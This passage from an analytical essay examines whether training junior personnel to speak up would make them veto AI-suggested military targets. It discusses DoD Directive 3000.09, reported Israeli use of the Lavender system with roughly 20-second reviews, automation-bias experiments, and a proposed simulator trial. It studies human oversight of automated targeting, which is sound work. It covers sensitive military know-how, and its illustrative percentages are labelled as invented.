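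The approver already has a veto and can use it by rejecting a target, which may take one click and no words, whereas a copilot has to interrupt the captain or take the controls. But the approver works from a summary on a screen, may handle dozens of cases a day, and may never find out which decisions were wrong. The machine that suggests the targets has no rank, but it is backed by the authority of the commander, who chose to use it and is waiting for targets.

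### The US rule on human judgment

The main US rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for a decision. Because the rule covers commanders and operators together, a system could arguably comply even if the commander did nearly all the judging.

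The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank the candidates first. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, so a weapon's exemption can depend on the approver's decision. But the directive has no test for whether the approver considered the selection or clicked by reflex.

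Software that only produces lists of targets may fall outside the directive, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

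Several of the directive's provisions are relevant to an approver. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. The directive doesn't cover what an operator should do when the commander disagrees.

The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. As of late October, the January 2023 version still seems to be the latest the Pentagon has published. Also in June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

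US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so the reply is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future.

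That change would matter more to an approver than any course. Suppose the software suggests 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and the approver has time to review 60. If nothing happens without approval, the other 40, including about four of the wrong ones, are safe for now. If the system acts unless somebody objects, all 40 are attacked, even though the approver is just as skilled and courageous.

### Twenty seconds per target

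The best-known reports of very short approval times concern the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched (Fortune, 2024). At one point its list held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that intelligence staff knew the system was right about 90% of the time. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

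An excerpt in Longreads (2024) states that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the machine had chosen someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, a copy of the Guardian's article, quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day this way and said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that before Lavender, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

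The IDF rejects this account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says that a person cannot be called a terrorist solely because he is listed in it. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must always identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

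Much of the disagreement arises because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require independent examination and still give officers a workload that leaves 20 seconds for it. The accounts do conflict directly on whether the army allowed officers to rely on the list, and outsiders cannot settle that. The six anonymous officers may also be untypical. However, the IDF's most direct answer to them would be a figure for how long its analysts spend on each target, and it gives none.

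If the 20-second figure is right for some units, junior approvers there would have had very little basis for an objection, even with speak-up training, because checking that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, at 20 seconds each, and nearly 6,200 hours, or about 770 shifts, at ten minutes each. A commander who wants the longer review has to provide the staff for it or accept fewer targets, and a junior approver cannot make that choice.

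*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that checks were cursory, likely because of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it, or to miss what the system does not flag. Of the three, only the pressure to approve targets resembles the authority gradient that the scripts are meant to overcome. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, from +972 Magazine, which published the original investigation, stresses that these weapons are not fully autonomous and that officers signed off strikes although they knew the system misidentified people. On that view, the officers were unwilling to check, which is a different problem from lacking the courage to object.

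### Errors nobody wants and strikes the commander wants

Every training trial described so far tests whether a junior will correct an error that nobody wants. An anaesthesiologist who orders the wrong treatment wants the patient to live, and a captain flying too low wants to land safely. The junior who speaks up gives them useful information, which a sensible senior will welcome once the surprise has passed.

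An approver will sometimes be in that position. If the software has confused two men with similar names, the commander presumably doesn't want to kill the wrong one, so a clear objection may be enough. The evidence from cockpits and operating theatres applies reasonably well to such cases, allowing for the change of setting.

In other cases the approver would have to refuse something the commander wants. The commander may know that the identification is doubtful and accept the risk, or expect civilian deaths and think the target worth them. The junior then has no new information to offer. The two disagree about how much risk or harm is acceptable, and a commander who has heard the objection twice may repeat the order. One of the officers in the Arab News article alleged that troops had permission to kill many civilians along with a militant and that, in practice, proportionality "did not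 exist". The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each strike. If the officer was right, an approver who rejected a target because of the expected deaths would have been opposing a policy.

None of the training trials tests this second kind of veto. In the nearest experiment, by Sydor and colleagues, most trainees obeyed an order to transfuse a patient who had refused blood. Nobody had taught them a script, so the experiment gives some idea of how strong obedience can be but doesn't test whether training would weaken it.

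The two-challenge rule is a poor guide here. The cockpit version applies when a captain fails to respond, so it doesn't cover a commander who firmly rejects both challenges. The hospital version allows an appeal up the chain of command, but that works only if the approver can reach a superior who disagrees with the commander in time. When the pressure for targets comes from above, the appeal may go to the people who created it.

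A first officer's own life is at stake, while an approver's usually is not.

Approvers may also agree with the strike. An officer in the Guardian's article said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Speak-up courses are meant for juniors who see a problem but are held back by rank, so they have little to offer someone who does not want to find a reason to refuse.

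### Five steps to a veto

A veto requires the same steps as a challenge, from noticing the error to persisting after a brush-off, but the approver needs the right words mainly when somebody questions the refusal. As a final step, the refusal must prevent the strike.

| Step | What the approver has to do | What a script trains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that some detail does not fit the target | Almost nothing |
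| Judge in time | Work out before the deadline that the doubt is serious | Nothing directly |
| Decide | Reject the target although the commander expects a yes | A little, by making refusal seem routine |
| Persist | Keep to the rejection when the commander pushes back | The most, by supplying the next thing to say |
| Stop | Have a rejection that blocks the strike | Nothing |

Improving one step is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an approver notices and correctly judges a bad target in time in 30% of cases, refuses and persists in half of those cases, and stops the strike with half of those refusals. The share of bad strikes stopped is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. If training raises the rate of refusing and persisting from 50% to 80%, the share rises to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12%, so 88 of every 100 bad strikes still go ahead.

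The assumed rise from 50% to 80% is about 0.76 standard deviations by the usual conversion from odds, which is larger than the 0.58 that Chen and colleagues found for nurses. A gain of 0.58 would raise the middle step to about 74% and the share of bad strikes stopped to 11%. The next table uses the same invented starting point and changes other steps.

| What changes | Noticed and judged in time | Refused and persisted | Refusal holds | Bad strikes stopped |
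|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Good training in refusing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Perfect training in refusing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15% |
| More time and information | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Every refusal stops the strike | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Good training and both other changes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 48% |

With these numbers, 85% of bad strikes would go through even if every approver were fearless. Doubling the share of errors that approvers notice would help just as much, and a commander can do that by allowing more time. The best argument for including training in a larger programme is that the other changes increase its effect. On its own, training adds 4.5 percentage points to the share of bad strikes stopped, but if approvers notice twice as many errors and their refusals always hold, it adds 18 (from 30% to 48%).

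Multiplying the steps assumes they are independent, but in practice they affect each other. Approvers who expect the commander to overrule them may stop looking for errors, because finding one only brings them trouble. Training may make people better at noticing errors, as it did in the study of ineffective chest compressions. If the course also raised the first step from 0.3 to 0.4, the result would be 16% instead of 12%. Nobody has published measurements of any of these steps in a working targeting cell, so the real values are unknown.

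The calculation also ignores correct targets that the approver rejects by mistake. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, as the officers said Lavender was, and an approver spots 60% of the wrong targets but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. Out of 100 suggestions, the approver rejects six wrong targets and nine correct ones. Most of the rejections would be mistaken, and a commander who learned this might reasonably start to override them. Better information would help the approver catch more wrong targets and reject fewer correct ones, which firmer language would not do.

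### Automation bias in experiments

The first step, noticing the error, deserves the most attention because the scripts help with it least, as the respiratory therapy students who missed breaches of sterile technique showed. With an automated system, people also miss errors because they stop checking.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person or a warning would reduce errors in using an automated aid. People monitored a simulated flight, alone or in two-person crews, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. They made commission errors when they followed a wrong instruction despite contradictory information, and omission errors when they missed an event because the aid had not flagged it. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

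The training result is encouraging for an approver, because approving a wrong target is a commission error. But the training was about the machine's fallibility, so it is better evidence for teaching approvers how the software goes wrong than for teaching them to confront a commander. The training also did not help with omission errors, which an approver would face when, for example, the software does not flag that a family has moved into the building.

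The result on crews matters because armed forces often add a second signature as a safeguard. If two approvers each missed 70% of bad targets independently, together they would miss 49%. The experiment gives a reason to expect less protection than that, because people who look at the same display tend to be misled in the same way, and each may assume that the other has checked. The IDF's procedure has an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. How much protection this gives depends on whether each of them re-examines the evidence or relies on the previous person's approval.

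National security decisions may be different because the stakes are higher. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on task difficulty, people's self-confidence, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

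A short course might therefore teach a recruit who distrusts the software just enough to trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so their experiment cannot show how a course would change one person's trust. The participants were also members of the public, with no commander waiting for an answer. A commander who wants targets would probably increase reliance on the machine's advice.

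Two experiments from 2025 used current AI systems in other fields. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose advice had no planted errors. Because every physician had the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but 20 hours did not make them immune to bad advice, even with no superior in the room and more than ten minutes per case.

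Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and paying for good performance had no consistent effect. The task was much less serious than approving a strike, but the finding about extra work probably matters for the design of a targeting screen. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, the screen discourages vetoes. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference.

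These experiments suggest that training people about the machine can reduce some errors but leaves many in place. They provide less evidence about rank, because nobody checking the machine had to disappoint a superior. The speak-up trials don't cover machine errors, because a human made the error in all of them. An approver has to deal with both the machine's errors and a superior's expectations.

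### The case for drilling refusal

There is still a good case that military training could achieve more than the weak results of single workshops suggest. A military unit can rehearse the same exchange every week until it becomes automatic, while a hospital has trouble finding 90 minutes for its interns. Practice also seems to have helped the students in the 1996 experiment and at the Calgary college.

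An agreed phrase could also help more in a targeting cell than on a ward. If everyone has learned that "I do not confirm" ends the discussion until a named officer has reviewed the file, the approver does not have to argue and the commander does not have to take the refusal personally. The cockpit drill for incapacitation has the same advantage. Commanders would also have practised responding to the phrase, so the training would address their behaviour as well as the junior's.

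Unlike junior doctors, soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse some orders. US military law requires service members to disobey patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. A course could teach that duty with realistic cases, so that approvers recognise such orders. This is the strongest argument that training might help with the second kind of veto, because the duty gives the junior a reason to refuse even if the commander disagrees.

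The duty is narrow, however. Under the same law, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his or her own risk. An approver who has 20 seconds to consider a doubt about one name on a list will rarely be looking at a patently illegal order. More often, the order is lawful if the identification is right, and the approver suspects that it isn't. Legal training would help approvers refuse the rare order to commit an atrocity, but it would do little to prevent ordinary misidentifications.

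### Time, information, protection and a working stop

Training would need to come with several other changes, the first being more time for the approver. Under the US doctrine, according to NDTV, AI is expected to shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing at it. A commander would have to decide to give some of the saved minutes to the approver. A minimum review time for targets that are not urgent would be easy to write into a procedure and to audit from the system's logs. Approvers could still wait out the timer without thinking, but lack of time would no longer be an excuse.

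Approvers also need information from outside the recommendation. If the screen shows only a score and a name, they have nothing to check the score against. The IDF's procedure for Habsora, a companion system that suggests buildings and other objects, requires the analyst to examine the basis of each suggestion independently. Any approver would need to do the same, and would need time for it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members must recognise when delegating a decision to a machine is inappropriate, instead of defaulting to its judgment (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The White House memorandum orders a curriculum for national security staff on the capabilities and limitations of AI, which could teach this.

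The Pentagon may lack the staff to support such teaching. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, approvers will not learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they cannot improve with practice.

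Protection from reprisal matters more for a soldier than for a nurse, because a commander can bring charges for disobedience as well as write a bad report. One option is a rule that nobody may punish an approver for a rejection made in good faith, with someone outside the unit reviewing rejections later. Another is to stop counting approvals per shift, since a count makes every refusal look like poor work. Neither change would be hard to make, but both depend on commanders believing that slower approvals are acceptable.

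The last requirement is that the approver's rejection stops the attack. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and it defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons as those whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Neither provision prevents a commander from sending a rejected target to another approver, who may confirm it without knowing about the first decision. For a rejection to be a veto rather than only a challenge, the system would have to record it, show it to anyone who later reviews the same target, and require a named senior officer to overrule it in writing.

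A commander could object that a veto gives too much power to the least experienced person involved, who may not know why a target matters. This objection is strong when troops are under fire and a delay could kill them. It is weaker for a target list prepared in advance, where a second look takes an hour or a day. Armed forces could reasonably give approvers a full veto over planned strikes and only a right to challenge urgent ones.

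### A trial nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published trial of speak-up training with weapon crews or people who approve targets. The US Navy's evaluations of crew resource management are the closest evidence, but the largest of them did not measure behaviour. Any claim that a script would make a junior approver veto an automated recommendation is therefore an extrapolation from cockpits and hospitals, and there is little evidence to extrapolate from when the commander wants the strike.

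The trial would be fairly easy to design. Approvers in a simulator would work through a queue of suggested targets, most of them correct, while an actor playing their commander pressed for decisions. Researchers would randomly assign approvers to learn an assertiveness script or not, and to have either 20 seconds or several minutes per target. The commander would sometimes accept a correction gladly and sometimes hear the objection and repeat the order. Counting both the correct targets rejected and the incorrect ones approved would show whether the training improved judgment or only made people reject more targets.

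Sample size would be the main obstacle if the researchers looked only at the final outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.5% to 12% in the share of bad strikes stopped, they would need nearly 700 people in each group if each person saw one bad target. Measuring noticing and refusing separately would require far fewer people. If 30% of approvers in both groups noticed the error, about 120 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of noticers who then refused.

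Participants in a simulator would also know that they were being watched, a problem the maternity-ward trial avoided. Airport security avoids it too, by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays during ordinary work. An armed force could put targets that it knows should be rejected into an approver's normal queue, with a technical block to prevent any strike on them. It would learn how often its approvers catch them, and the approvers would get feedback that their work otherwise lacks.
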